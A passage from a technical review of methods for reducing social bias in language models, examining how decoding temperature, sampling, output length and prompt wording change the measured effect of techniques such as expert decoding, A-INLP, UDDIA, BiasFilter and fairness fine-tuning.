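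Liu and colleagues filter the original model's probabilities with top-k or top-p before they apply the experts. This keeps incoherent tokens out of the text, but it also limits the experts to adjusting the probabilities of tokens that the original model already favoured.

Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, applied the same formula to social bias. They trained the expert on anti-stereotypical sentences and the anti-expert on stereotypical ones. The sentences were mostly based on Reddit posts, with only about 500 of each type for gender. When there are more than two groups, it is unclear which other group's attributes count as the anti-stereotype, so they also tested a version with an ordinary, untuned model as the expert.

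### Removing a direction inside the model

A language model represents the text so far as a vector, a long list of numbers. If the vectors for texts about men and women differ mainly along one direction, a developer can subtract the part of each vector that lies along that direction. For example, suppose a vector has just two numbers and the first encodes gender. If a prompt about a woman gives (3, 4) and the same prompt about a man gives (−3, 4), setting the first number to zero turns both into (0, 4). The model would then continue both prompts in the same way.

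A-INLP, or autoregressive iterative nullspace projection, removes many such directions. Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, trained a simple classifier to predict the group from the vector, removed the direction it relied on, and trained another classifier on what remained. After 80 rounds for gender, the classifier was right about 33% of the time, which is chance for the three classes they used.

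At each step of generation, the method computes one set of token probabilities from the cleaned vector and another from the original vector, then mixes them:

final p(w) = m · p_cleaned(w) + (1 − m) · p_original(w)

The weight m can be fixed or can change with each token. When it changes, it depends on a list of 500 "bias-sensitive" words, such as "captain" and "midwife". These words lie far along a gender direction computed from ten word pairs like "he" and "she". The more strongly gendered the likely next words are, the larger m becomes. When none of the likely words is on the list, the original model runs unchanged.

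Activation steering applies a similar subtraction to newer models. Chand and colleagues derived a direction v from pairs such as "He is" and "She is", and changed the internal vector h to

h − s · (projection of h onto v)

with s = 1, which removes the component completely. One version acts on the next-to-last layer and a stronger version on the last five.

Removing one direction may not be enough. Chand and colleagues cite Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg, who found that biased concepts could stay clustered after such a projection. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested the idea on reward models, which score a language model's answers. In one reward model, a classifier could almost perfectly separate two classes of answers related to a length bias. Removing a single direction lowered the classifier's score from 0.996 to 0.509, where 0.5 is chance. Other, more complex biases did not follow this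 pattern. None of these biases concerned social groups, so the result shows only that the number of directions can vary between biases.

### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on text of the desired kind, such as neutral answers to questions that invite a stereotype. Tong and colleagues tested a simple version for comparison by training their target models directly on the anti-stereotypical sentences. This took about 20 minutes, compared with five for the small experts, and left no strength setting to adjust afterwards.

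Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers instead. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, training minimises

−log σ( β · [ log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B)) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen reference model, β is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as A gains probability relative to B. BiasDPO, one of the techniques that Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFilter*, used for comparison, applies this loss to hand-made pairs of more and less biased answers.

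Weight editing changes only some of a model's weights. In the version of BiasEdit that Chand and colleagues tested, small auxiliary networks compute an update to the model's next-to-last layer. One training loss pushes the edited model towards giving stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences equal probability, and a second limits the damage to its other predictions.

UDDIA, the technique of Yang and colleagues that reduced both toxicity and the toxicity gap, updates a model during generation. It changes only the "bias terms", which are constants that the layers add to their outputs and have nothing to do with social bias. Before each token, it checks whether the predicted words fit one group's typical vocabulary much better than another's. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it adjusts the constants to reduce the mutual information between the next token w and the group g:

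I = Σ_g Σ_w p(w) · p(g | w) · log( p(g | w) / p(g) )

This quantity is zero when the next token carries no information about the group. If "midwife" is strongly associated with women, p(women | midwife) is well above p(women), and making "midwife" less likely lowers the sum. UDDIA estimates p(g | w) from how close a word is to directions computed from seed words for each group. Another term accounts for the preceding text, so the method interferes less with words that the context already calls for.

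### Choosing among candidates

Cheng and colleagues' BiasFilter generates several candidate beginnings, scores them for fairness, discards the worst and extends the rest. It does not change the model or its probabilities. In one configuration, it scores up to eight candidates every 128 tokens, keeps four, and returns the best text at 512 tokens.

The scores come from a separate reward model. To build its training data, Cheng and colleagues collected 30,000 responses from five language models, had GPT-4 rate how stereotyped each one was, and paired the best and worst response to each prompt. After further checks, 4,195 pairs remained. DPO training on these pairs produced a model π, and the reward for a partial text compares π with its reference model π₀:

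reward = Σ_k (1/k) · log( π(token k) / π₀(token k) )

where k is a token's position in the text. A token adds to the reward if fairness training made it more likely, and early tokens count for more than late ones.

### The settings in the original tests

| Technique | Tested by | Prompts | Output length | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sheng and colleagues (2020) | Regard templates | Up to 40 tokens | Top-k 40, temperature 0.7 |
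| Self-debiasing | Schick and colleagues | 1,225 from RealToxicityPrompts | 20 tokens | Beam search, width 3 |
| Experts (toxicity) | Liu and colleagues | 10,000 from RealToxicityPrompts | Up to 20 tokens | Top-p 0.9 |
| Experts (social bias) | Tong and colleagues | BOLD | Up to 15 tokens | Top-p 0.9, temperature 1 |
| A-INLP | Liang and colleagues | Regard templates, sentences from five text collections | Up to 30 tokens | Temperature 1, repetition penalty 1.5 |
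| UDDIA (social bias) | Yang and colleagues | Regard templates, adapted BOLD prompts | Up to 30 tokens | Top-k 40, top-p 0.9, temperature 0.7 |
| BiasFilter | Cheng and colleagues | Two benchmarks, CEB and FairMT | Up to 512 or 150 tokens | Top-k |
| Steering, editing, instruction | Chand and colleagues | StereoSet | No text generated | None |

In the table, only Cheng and colleagues generated more than 40 tokens. Chand and colleagues generated no text, because they compared the probabilities a model assigned to ready-made sentences. Their results therefore have no output length or sampling method to generalise from.

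The A-INLP settings need particular caution because Liang and colleagues chose them by tuning. They tried maximum lengths from 20 to 40 tokens and temperatures from 1 to 1.5, and kept the values that gave the best results. If the effect varies within those ranges, their published figures reflect favourable settings.

Mitigation techniques have also been tested narrowly in ways other than generation settings. Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) observed in *ROBBIE* that most of the recent work on mitigation covered only one metric, one demographic category such as gender, or one model.

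### Why temperature should matter

Suppose that a biased token has probability p_b and a neutral one p_n, and that a technique multiplies the biased token's probability by a. The odds of the biased token against the neutral one become a · p_b / p_n. Temperature t then raises every probability to the power 1/t, so the odds become

(a · p_b / p_n)^(1/t) = a^(1/t) · (p_b / p_n)^(1/t)

The last factor is the untreated model's odds at the same temperature, so the technique multiplies those odds by a^(1/t). A penalty of 0.5 multiplies them by 0.25 at temperature 0.5, by 0.5 at temperature 1 and by 0.71 at temperature 2.

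For a biased token at 0.7 and a neutral one at 0.3, with no other candidates, the probability of choosing the biased token is:

| Decoding | Untreated | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Greedy | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At temperature 1, the two penalties look almost equally good. Under greedy decoding, the weaker penalty of 0.5 has no effect, because it lowers the biased token only to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, which is still above the other token's 0.3. The stronger penalty of 0.4 lowers it to 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so greedy decoding never picks it. The switch happens at a penalty of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. In self-debiasing with λ at 50, the penalty is 0.5 when the biased instruction raises the token's probability from 0.70 to 0.714, and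 0.4 when it raises it to 0.718, so a difference of 0.004 would decide the greedy result.

Mitigation would change the token that greedy decoding picks for some prompts but not others. Its effect under greedy decoding should therefore depend on how many prompts have two leading tokens with similar probabilities, and could be much larger or much smaller than its effect at temperature 1.

The effect also depends on whether a program applies the penalty before or after temperature. If it applies temperature first, the penalty changes the odds by a factor of a at every temperature, rather than a^(1/t). Two implementations of the same published formula could therefore behave differently at any temperature other than 1.

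For the expert method, the same algebra shows that at temperature t the factor (p⁺/p⁻)^s becomes (p⁺/p⁻)^(s/t). Halving the temperature changes this factor as much as doubling the strength s, so at temperature 0.5, a strength tuned at 1 no longer has the effect it was tuned for. Truncation can also limit the method. If top-k is 1, only one token is left before the experts act, so they can't change the output. The same happens with top-p at 0.9 whenever the original model gives its first choice a probability above 0.9. With truncation, the experts should therefore help least where the model is most confident of a stereotype.

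High temperatures should cause a different problem for self-debiasing, because they bring in more of the rare tokens that it hardly penalises.

BiasFilter chooses among candidate texts, so it needs candidates that differ. If each of eight independent candidates has a 0.7 chance of being biased and the scorer is perfect, the output is biased only when all eight are, which has a probability of 0.7⁸, or about 6%. At temperature 0.5, where the chance per candidate rises to 0.84, that probability is about 25%. Under greedy decoding all eight candidates are identical, so choosing among them has no effect. The actual procedure keeps and extends partial texts, which complicates the calculation, but it should also stop working as temperature approaches zero.

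### Why length should matter

A trigger or an instruction stays at the start of the text while the output grows. Six trigger tokens before a five-token prompt make up more than half of the model's input when it generates its first token, but only about 1% after 500 tokens. Influence does not shrink in proportion to this share, and a model can keep responding to an instruction from far back in the text. But the trigger search optimises the probability of short phrases directly after the prompt, which gives no reason to expect the trigger's influence to last. Cheng and colleagues likewise describe prompt-based methods as lacking fine control in long outputs.

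Self-debiasing should be vulnerable to the same fading as a trigger, even though it acts on every token. It finds suspect tokens by comparing the model's predictions with and without an instruction at the start. If that instruction loses influence as the text grows, the difference between the two predictions, Δ, approaches zero and the penalty disappears.

The expert models and the projections do not depend on a prefix, but they were also trained on short texts. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues used about 650 comments containing 40,960 training tokens, an average of 63 per comment. Liang and colleagues trained their classifiers on sentences and parts of sentences. At the five-hundredth token, both methods would be handling text much longer than anything in this training data.

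UDDIA's effect on social bias might grow stronger as a text gets longer, because Yang and colleagues restore the original constants only at the start of each prompt, so adjustments can accumulate. Adjustments don't accumulate when they use UDDIA against toxicity, because they restore the constants before every token.

In BiasFilter, the factor 1/k gives early tokens more weight. In a 512-token text, the weights of the first 128 tokens add up to about 5.4, and those of the last 128 to only 0.29. Candidates with the same beginning get the same score for it, so the filter can still choose between their endings. But a candidate with a fair beginning and a biased ending could easily beat one with the opposite pattern.

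Even a technique that works equally well on every token can have a measured effect that depends on text length. In the earlier example, two groups had a 1% and a 0.5% chance of toxicity per token. If a technique halves both chances, the gap between the groups in the share of texts with at least one toxic token falls from 4.7 to 2.4 percentage points at 10 tokens. At 200 tokens, the gap rises slightly, from 23.3 to 23.9 points, so by this measure the technique no longer has a benefit.

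However, Liang and colleagues found that once their method had corrected the first sensitive token, the rest of the text was much less biased even without further intervention. A model bases each new word on the text so far, so an early correction can affect what follows. If this holds for long texts, even a prefix whose direct influence fades quickly might have a lasting effect.

### Why prompts should matter

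Every technique learns what counts as bias from particular examples. Sheng and colleagues (2020) searched for triggers using the Regard templates, one phrase for each group (such as "the woman"), and 302 example continuations. The objective does not reward a trigger for working on a news report or a job reference.

Tests of A-INLP's classifier show this weakness directly, though they don't measure the effect on generated text. When trained only on simple templates, the classifier identified the group correctly in 91.4% of similar sentences but in only 53.6% of more varied ones from sources such as Reddit and film reviews. Adding varied sentences and sentence fragments to the training data raised the second figure to only 63.7%. A projection can remove only what the classifiers have learned to detect, so it should leave more of the group's influence in place when the phrasing is unfamiliar.

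Word lists have a similar limit. If a stereotype is expressed in ordinary words that are not on A-INLP's list, the weight m stays low and the original model's probabilities barely change. For example, "She stayed at home while he ran the company" contains a familiar stereotype, but only its pronouns are especially gendered.

The expert method should work best on text that resembles its training sentences. A model that has learned stereotypes from blunt Reddit comments may assign no unusual probabilities to a polite memo that describes a woman as "supportive" and a man as "decisive". Then p⁺ and p⁻ are nearly equal, so their ratio is close to 1 and the formula barely changes the original probabilities. The reward model in BiasFilter has somewhat broader training data, covering age, gender, race and religion in both continuations and conversations, but its prompts also come from templates.

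Self-debiasing and fairness instructions need no such examples and could apply to any topic the model knows about, but their effect can depend on how they are worded. When Schick and colleagues removed the words "Question:" and "Answer:" from the template they used to ask models about biased text, accuracy dropped severely for almost every model. That template is used to diagnose bias, not to generate text, but the self-debiasing instruction relies on the same ability to recognise bias, so small changes in phrasing may also alter its effect.

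## Does a mitigation still work when the output is shorter or longer?

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test of this question on UDDIA, their technique that adjusts some of a model's constants during generation. They compared GPT-2 with and without UDDIA at four output lengths. UDDIA narrowed the gender gap at every length, but the share it removed ranged from 8% to 43%. The longest output was only 50 tokens, or about 40 words. Other researchers have tested mitigations on essays and on the long reasoning of newer models, but without a short version of the same task for comparison.

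### UDDIA from 20 to 50 tokens

The prompts were the Regard templates, each with a male and a female version. In their standard test, Yang and colleagues generated 100 continuations of each prompt and measured the gaps between the sexes in regard (R), sentiment (S) and toxicity (T). They then combined the three:

combined gap = √( (R² + S² + T²) / 3 )

For untreated GPT-2 at 30 tokens, the three gaps were 5.57, 2.89 and 1.62, which gives 3.74. The length test reports only the combined figure:

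| Maximum length | Gap, untreated GPT-2 | Gap with UDDIA | Effect | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 3.25 | 2.98 | 0.27 | 8% |
| 30 tokens | 3.74 | 2.13 | 1.61 | 43% |
| 40 tokens | 2.48 | 2.21 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 50 tokens | 3.16 | 1.97 | 1.19 | 38% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that UDDIA shows "consistent debiasing effectiveness". The direction of the effect is consistent across lengths, but its size varies and is largest at 30 tokens, the length they used for their main results. They also chose UDDIA's learning rate and two other parameters partly by overall performance, so 30 tokens may be a favourable length for it.

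The length test has no error bars, but the main results at 30 tokens do, from five runs. The untreated model's regard gap, for example, had a standard deviation of 1.18. If the three gaps vary independently, the combined gap has a standard deviation of about 0.66 per run without UDDIA and 0.12 with it. If the spread is similar at the other lengths, the effect of 0.27 at 20 and 40 tokens is less than one standard error, even if each figure in the table is an average of five runs, so neither result on its own is evidence that UDDIA helped. The effect at 30 tokens is much larger than the noise. The effect at 50 tokens is too if it is an average of five runs, but it is borderline if it comes from a single run. All four effects point the same way, which would happen by chance about one time in sixteen if UDDIA did nothing.

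The effect is small at 20 and 40 tokens for different reasons. From 30 to 50 tokens, the treated model's gap stays close to 2, while the untreated model's gap moves between 2.48 and 3.74. The effect at 40 tokens is therefore small mostly because the untreated model's gap was low, so UDDIA had less to remove. At 20 tokens, the untreated model's gap is about as high as at 50, but the treated model's gap is 2.98, which is well above 2.13 given how little the treated model varied between runs. UDDIA's adjustments may accumulate as the text grows, which would explain a weak effect in very short texts, but one data point can't confirm this.

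The combined gap is also a poor measure of toxicity. At 30 tokens, toxicity contributes only 6% of the untreated model's squared total, while regard contributes about three quarters. The combined gap can also fall while one of its parts grows, as it did when Yang and colleagues tried a version of UDDIA that adjusts fewer constants. The combined gap fell from 3.74 to 3.00, but the sentiment gap rose from 2.89 to 4.37. It is therefore unknown whether UDDIA narrowed the toxicity gap at 20, 40 or 50 tokens.

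The ranking of techniques is equally uncertain, because Yang and colleagues varied the length only for UDDIA and untreated GPT-2. At 30 tokens, their published gaps imply combined effects of 0.65 for self-debiasing, 0.46 for an adversarial trigger and 0.40 for A-INLP, compared with 1.61 for UDDIA. At 20 and 40 tokens, UDDIA's effect is smaller than any of those three, so it would rank last of the four if the other techniques worked as well at those lengths as they do at 30.

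### Why longer tests are rare

Detoxification research has often kept to the 20-token limit that Gehman and colleagues used for RealToxicityPrompts in 2020. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, a 2025 detoxification paper, still uses 20 tokens on 1,000 of the same prompts, "following prior work". Yang and colleagues did the same in their detoxification experiments to compare their results with those of Liu and colleagues. Keeping the length fixed makes techniques easier to compare, but 20-token results don't show how any of the techniques performs at 200 tokens.

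Some newer methods choose each token based partly on what text is likely to follow. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) steer each token by estimating how likely the rest of the text is to stay non-toxic. A large language model can't calculate this exactly because there are too many possible continuations, so they train a much simpler model to imitate its continuations and do the calculation on that. This lowered average toxicity from 0.254 to 0.015. Their changes to the simple model improved its forecasts most for the next few tokens, where its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) fell by 60%, compared with 10 to 15% overall. The method may therefore be better at avoiding nearby toxic words than ones hundreds of tokens away, although it updates its forecast at every step. The result also covers only overall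 toxicity, not differences between groups.

Cheng and colleagues tested BiasFilter, their method of choosing among candidate texts, on outputs of up to 512 tokens. The only length they varied was the number of tokens between checks, and about 128 gave the best balance of fairness and running time. This result does not show whether BiasFilter removes as much bias from a 100-token answer as from a 500-token one.

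A mitigation can also change the output length. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that its detoxified model wrote shorter continuations on average and sometimes produced only the end marker, leaving an empty text. Evaluators then have to decide how to score it. *GLaM* (2021), a report on a large Google model, gave empty continuations a toxicity of 0 because Perspective does not accept them, and noted that an empty text could represent a chatbot refusing to respond.

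Counting empty texts as 0 or leaving them out can affect the measured gap between groups. Suppose texts about two groups have average scores of 0.10 and 0.06, and a technique empties 30% of the texts about the first group and 10% of those about the second, without changing the average score of the rest. If empty texts count as 0, the averages fall to 0.07 and 0.054, and the gap shrinks from 0.04 to 0.016. If they are left out, the gap stays at 0.04. Because a technique can produce empty texts, setting the same length limit for the models with and without it doesn't ensure that their outputs are the same length.

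### Fairness instructions in essays

Jeung, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text*, tested two kinds of mitigation on essays. Their benchmark, LTF-TEST, has 11,948 prompts covering 14 topics and 10 demographic categories such as gender, religion and age. Each prompt presupposes that one group is better than another, as in "Why are women better leaders than men?", and asks for an essay with an introduction, five reasons and a conclusion. A paired prompt swaps the groups.

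A fine-tuned Llama 3 model scores each essay. It gives 2 for strong favouritism towards the group that the question praises, 1 for mild favouritism, 0 for a balanced essay, and −1 for an essay that argues the opposite. The scorer agreed with human annotations on 90.6% of essays, close to the 91.7% agreement between humans. For two groups, the measure is

favouritism towards women over men = (average score when the question praises women) − (average score when it praises men)

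A model scores 0 on this measure if it always argues for the side the question takes, or if it always writes a balanced essay. For each category, Jeung and colleagues average each group's favouritism over all the groups they compare it with, and call the variance of those averages the degree of bias. They also count extreme essays, which are those that score 2 or −1.

They then added a fairness instruction to the prompts. The short version was "please do not rely on stereotypes", and a detailed version explained what relying on stereotypes means. These are the results, averaged over the ten categories:

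| Model | Degree of bias: no instruction | Short | Detailed | Extreme essays: no instruction | Short | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.239 | 0.294 | 0.268 | 70% | 49% | 31% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.158 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 49% | 27% | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.245 | 0.265 | 0.223 | 54% | 58% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.120 | 0.185 | 0.150 | 78% | 47% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.184 | 0.159 | 67% | 42% | 33% |

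The short instruction raised the degree of bias in all five models, though the change in Mixtral was negligible. In four of the five, it also made extreme essays much rarer. Both can happen if the instruction tones down essays about one group more than essays about the other. For example, if essays that praise women average 1.6 and essays that praise men average 1.2, favouritism towards women is 0.4. If the instruction lowers those averages to 1.2 and 0.5, essays about both groups are milder on average, but favouritism towards women rises to 0.7. Jeung and colleagues report this pattern for gender. They found that the short instruction reduced favouritism overall, but by more when the question praised men.

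In a category with two groups, the 54% rise in GPT-3.5's degree of bias corresponds to favouritism that is only about 24% stronger. The degree of bias is a variance, so it grows with the square of the favouritism.

The averages also hide differences between categories. The effect of the short instruction depended on the group at least as much as on the model. For race and ethnicity, the instruction lowered the degree of bias in four models and left it unchanged in GPT-3.5. For socioeconomic status, the instruction increased bias in all five. The models already favoured poorer people over richer ones in these essays, and Jeung and colleagues suggest that the instruction strengthened a tendency to protect the disadvantaged.

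None of this shows that length caused the failure, because Jeung and colleagues did not ask for one-sentence answers to the same questions. The cause could equally be the leading questions, the essay format or the scoring. The researchers acknowledge that their findings may not apply to short outputs. *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (2026) cites their benchmark, LTF-TEST, for the claim that harms can "persist or re-emerge" in long narratives. The benchmark does not show this, because it contains no narratives and no short texts from which a harm could re-emerge. It also measures favouritism, not toxicity, and an essay can favour one group without containing a toxic sentence.

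The scorer rates the introduction, reasons and conclusion separately before it gives an overall score. Comparing these ratings would show whether an instruction loses influence as an essay goes on, but the published results combine them.

### Fine-tuning for essays, stories and short answers

Because the instructions failed, Jeung and colleagues tried fine-tuning. Their method, REGARD-FT, pairs disrespectful questions with respectful answers. For example, the answer to "Why are men not good at communicating in relationships?" rejects the premise and says that gender does not determine communication skills. After fine-tuning on 1,000 such pairs about women and 1,000 about men, the disparity between the sexes in LTF-TEST essays fell by 34.6%, and accuracy on BBQ's multiple-choice questions rose by 1.4 percentage points.

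The same fine-tuned model improved on both a very long and a very short format, which is some evidence that the direction of the effect carries over. But both improvements could have causes that would not reduce bias in ordinary writing. The training examples reject questions much like those in LTF-TEST, so the model may have learned to reject false premises. That would not help with a story or a job reference, where the prompt has no premise to reject. The BBQ figure averages ambiguous questions with questions that the text answers definitely, so better reading comprehension could produce a gain of 1.4 points without any change in stereotyping. The sizes of the two improvements can't be compared, because one is a relative fall in favouritism and the other is a difference in accuracy.

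A good BBQ score is also a poor guide to bias in long text in general. In *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025) turned BBQ's questions into story openings, with neutral placeholders instead of descriptions of the characters, and had language models continue them. The bias they measured in the stories was inconsistent with the bias in the multiple-choice version. The models they tested had no added mitigation, but the finding means that a better BBQ score cannot replace a test on stories.

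Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, built datasets for both short and long output. They wanted to control how often a model describes a nurse, for example, as male or female when it answers the same request many times. Their technique adds a hidden marker for each gender to the model's vocabulary. The model first picks a marker, then writes text to match it. One part of the training sets the probability of each marker, for example to 50% each, and another teaches the model to follow the marker it picked.

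The method worked well when the task was only to generate the attribute. For American occupations with a target of equal numbers, Qwen2.5-7B's average distance from the target fell from 31 percentage points to 6, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 36 to 9. Ordinary DPO training was worse than no training, with a distance of 50 points, meaning the model always chose the same gender. Jiang and colleagues also set up a story-generation task, but they claim precise control only for attributes. The design suggests that long text would be harder to control, because the marker fixes a balance at the first token and everything after that depends on how well the model keeps to it. Even a perfect balance of male and female nurses would not determine how the stories portray them.

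### Long reasoning before a short answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps can make up most of the output, but benchmarks such as BBQ score only the short final answer. Several researchers have tested reasoning as a mitigation because it lengthens a model's output and could help it identify a stereotype.

Studies conflict on whether reasoning reduces bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that turning on reasoning weakened implicit social bias in some model families but left associations between non-social words intact. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) calls step-by-step prompting a superficial and unreliable way to reduce gender bias, and found that the reductions did not generalise across settings. Larger size and reasoning training made models reason more correctly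 but did not reduce the bias. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) found that reasoning models were more accurate than their base versions but in many cases amplified stereotypes, particularly when the question was ambiguous.

More reasoning is not reliably worse either. In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model reasoned longer, on average, before wrong answers than before right ones, across three benchmarks and every demographic category. But length was a poor predictor of bias in individual answers. A simple explanation for the average difference could be that hard questions lead to both more reasoning and more mistakes.

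In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced a model to begin its reasoning with a stereotyped step, and found that the later steps tended to justify it. The models wrote a word like "wait" or "but" in 12 to 33% of cases, yet usually still reached the biased conclusion. Conversely, Liang and colleagues found that an early correction makes the rest of a text less biased.

Asking a model to review its finished answer lowered BBQ accuracy in all four models that Feng and colleagues tried. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 91.0% in Qwen3-8B and from 90.6% to 63.7% in Qwen2.5-7B. On UnQover, another set of questions that give too little information to answer, the review raised accuracy in two of the four models.

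Feng and colleagues' own technique, Self-Debias (unrelated to the self-debiasing of Schick and colleagues), trains the model to correct itself while it reasons. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on fair reasoning that GPT-4o wrote for 10,000 BBQ questions, and on examples of revising a biased response. They then applied a version of DPO to pairs of texts with the same beginning but different continuations, so that the training penalised the biased continuation and not the sound steps before it. Finally, they trained the model further on 5,000 unlabelled questions, keeping its revised answers only when the last few revisions agreed.

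They compared the original and the trained model on 1,000 BBQ questions, without forcing any biased steps:

| | Qwen3-8B | With Self-Debias |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Wrong answers | 89 | 26 |
| Wrong answers with stereotyped reasoning | 29.2% | 23.1% |
| Stereotyped steps, out of all steps | 9.3% | 8.0% |

Wrong answers fell by 71%, but the share of stereotyped steps fell by only 14%. Based on the percentages for wrong answers, 26 of them contained stereotyped reasoning before training and 6 did afterwards. Most stereotyped steps must therefore belong to correct answers. If every answer had the same number of steps, the 26 wrong answers could account for at most 28% of the original model's stereotyped steps, and the 6 for at most 8% of the trained model's. Wrong answers tend to have longer reasoning, which would raise these limits somewhat, but most of the trained model's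 stereotyped steps would still belong to correct answers.

The gain in accuracy also calls for caution, because the test questions come from the same benchmark as the main training data. In Feng and colleagues' main comparison, the original Qwen3-8B already scored 95.2% on BBQ and the trained model scored 97.0%, a gain of 1.8 points rather than 6.3. The difference between the untrained model's two scores, 91.1% and 95.2%, is too large to be chance in a sample of 1,000, so the two evaluations must have differed in some other way.

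A remaining reasoning step that mentions a stereotype to reject it is harmless, and counting it as stereotyped would understate the improvement. But if the remaining steps do rely on stereotypes, a user who reads the reasoning sees nearly as many of them as before the mitigation, even though the model gives far fewer wrong answers on the benchmark.

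## Does a mitigation still work under a different temperature or sampling method?

Mitigation appears to have kept working in two experiments that varied the decoding settings of a mitigated system. Neither experiment measured the unmitigated system at every setting, so the size of the mitigation's effect under different decoding is unknown. Those baselines are needed because changing the temperature or sampling method can by itself narrow the gap between groups or change which group a model treats worse.

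### How sampling alone narrows a gap

The fullest evidence on sampling comes from older models without bias mitigation. In 2022, Dhamala and colleagues tested the smallest GPT-2 and GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open replica of the GPT-3 design. They used BOLD's gender prompts and a version of the Regard templates extended to eleven groups, including Muslims, atheists and lesbians. They varied top-p from 0.1 to 0.9, temperature from 0.4 to 0.9, and top-k from 10 to 2,000. At each setting, they generated 100 texts per prompt, cut each text to one sentence, and measured the share with negative regard or negative sentiment.

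The average gap between related groups tended to shrink as p, k or the temperature went up. The GPT-2 example from earlier and a second one from GPT-Neo, both for negative regard, show how:

| Change in decoding | Better-treated group | Worse-treated group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, higher temperature | Women: 15.6% to 28.1% | Men: 26.6% to 32.9% | 11.0 to 4.8 points |
| GPT-Neo, higher p | Christians: 14.2% to 34.9% | Atheists: 37.6% to 45.5% | 23.4 to 10.6 points |

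Both gaps fall by more than half, and the ratios fall from 1.7 to 1.2 and from 2.6 to 1.3, but only because women and Christians lose most of their advantage.

As p rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of negative words rose from 0.34% to 1.67% in texts about Christians, but only from 2.26% to 2.63% in texts about atheists. At p = 0.1 the model almost always takes its first choice, so these figures suggest that its first choices were rarely negative for Christians and more often negative for atheists. A higher p lets in less likely words, which seem to differ less between the two groups. Raising p therefore changes what a measured gap reflects, from mostly the model's most likely continuations to nearly everything it might write.

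A change in sampling can therefore look like the effect of a mitigation. Suppose a researcher takes the untreated gap between men and women from a paper that used a low temperature, then tests a new technique at a high one. Even if the technique does nothing, the gap falls from 11.0 to 4.8 points, and the researcher reports an effect of 6.2 points, or 56% of the gap. For comparison, UDDIA's best result in the length test removed 43% of its gap, which was defined differently. Dhamala and colleagues warned that comparing mitigation results from different decoding setups could mislead in this way. Of the ten earlier fairness papers they checked, three did not state their decoding settings, and the other seven did not all use the same ones.

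Changing the decoding settings can also reverse which group a model treats better. In GPT-2's texts, Christians fared better than Muslims on sentiment until p reached about 0.65, and Muslims fared better above that. In GPT-Neo's texts, the better-treated group switched between Black and white people at a k of about 250. The default p in the generation script of Hugging Face's widely used library was 0.9 at the time, so a researcher who kept the default and one who chose 0.5 would have disagreed about which religion GPT-2 treated worse.

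Dhamala and colleagues tested whether negativity rose with randomness because the scorers misread the stranger text that random sampling produces. On 164 texts that human raters had judged to be of low quality, the automatic labels still correlated with human ones, at 0.72 for regard and 0.51 for sentiment. The researchers also shuffled some of the words in 1,489 good sentences. Shuffling half the words lowered the share scored as negative in regard from 23.9% to 21.7%, so scrambling can't explain the rise in negativity. However, shuffling doesn't introduce unusual words, as a high temperature does.

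### Does more randomness make text more hostile?

Another experiment suggested the opposite. Das and Balke (2022), in *Quantifying Bias from Decoding Techniques in Natural Language Generation*, tested six models: GPT-2 Large, two sizes of GPT-Neo and three of GPT-3. Their prompts described a Black or a white person in terms of respect or occupation. For each of ten prompts per group and topic, they generated 150 continuations of 50 tokens at each decoding setting, and measured the share that a classifier marked as toxic or that VADER marked as strongly negative. They calculated how consistently each share rose or fell as one setting changed.

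Toxicity mostly fell as temperature rose. For the prompts about respect for Black people, 19 of the 21 published correlations between temperature and toxicity are negative. The two exceptions are GPT-2 Large with p at 0.3 and GPT-3 Curie with p at 0.9. Negative sentiment also fell, though less consistently. Raising p lowered both measures at high temperatures but had no clear effect at low temperatures. Changing k or the beam width had no consistent effect.

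The significance tests behind these conclusions are unreliable. One correlation of −0.01 has a p-value of 0.03, which is impossible with only eight temperatures, and one of 0.97 has a p-value of 0.30. The correlations themselves are more convincing. With eight temperatures, a rank correlation is significant at the usual 5% level if its absolute value exceeds about 0.74. Seventeen of the 21 toxicity correlations meet this condition, and 15 of those are negative.

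The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly. Dhamala and colleagues scored regard and mild negativity in single sentences, whereas Das and Balke scored toxicity and strong negativity in longer texts. But both results could be right. If a hostile word is among the most probable after a prompt, more randomness makes it appear less often, which is how Das and Balke explain their result. If the most probable words are harmless, more randomness makes hostile ones appear more often. Whether randomness increases or reduces hostility would then depend on how hostile the model's most probable continuations are, which varies with the prompt and the group.

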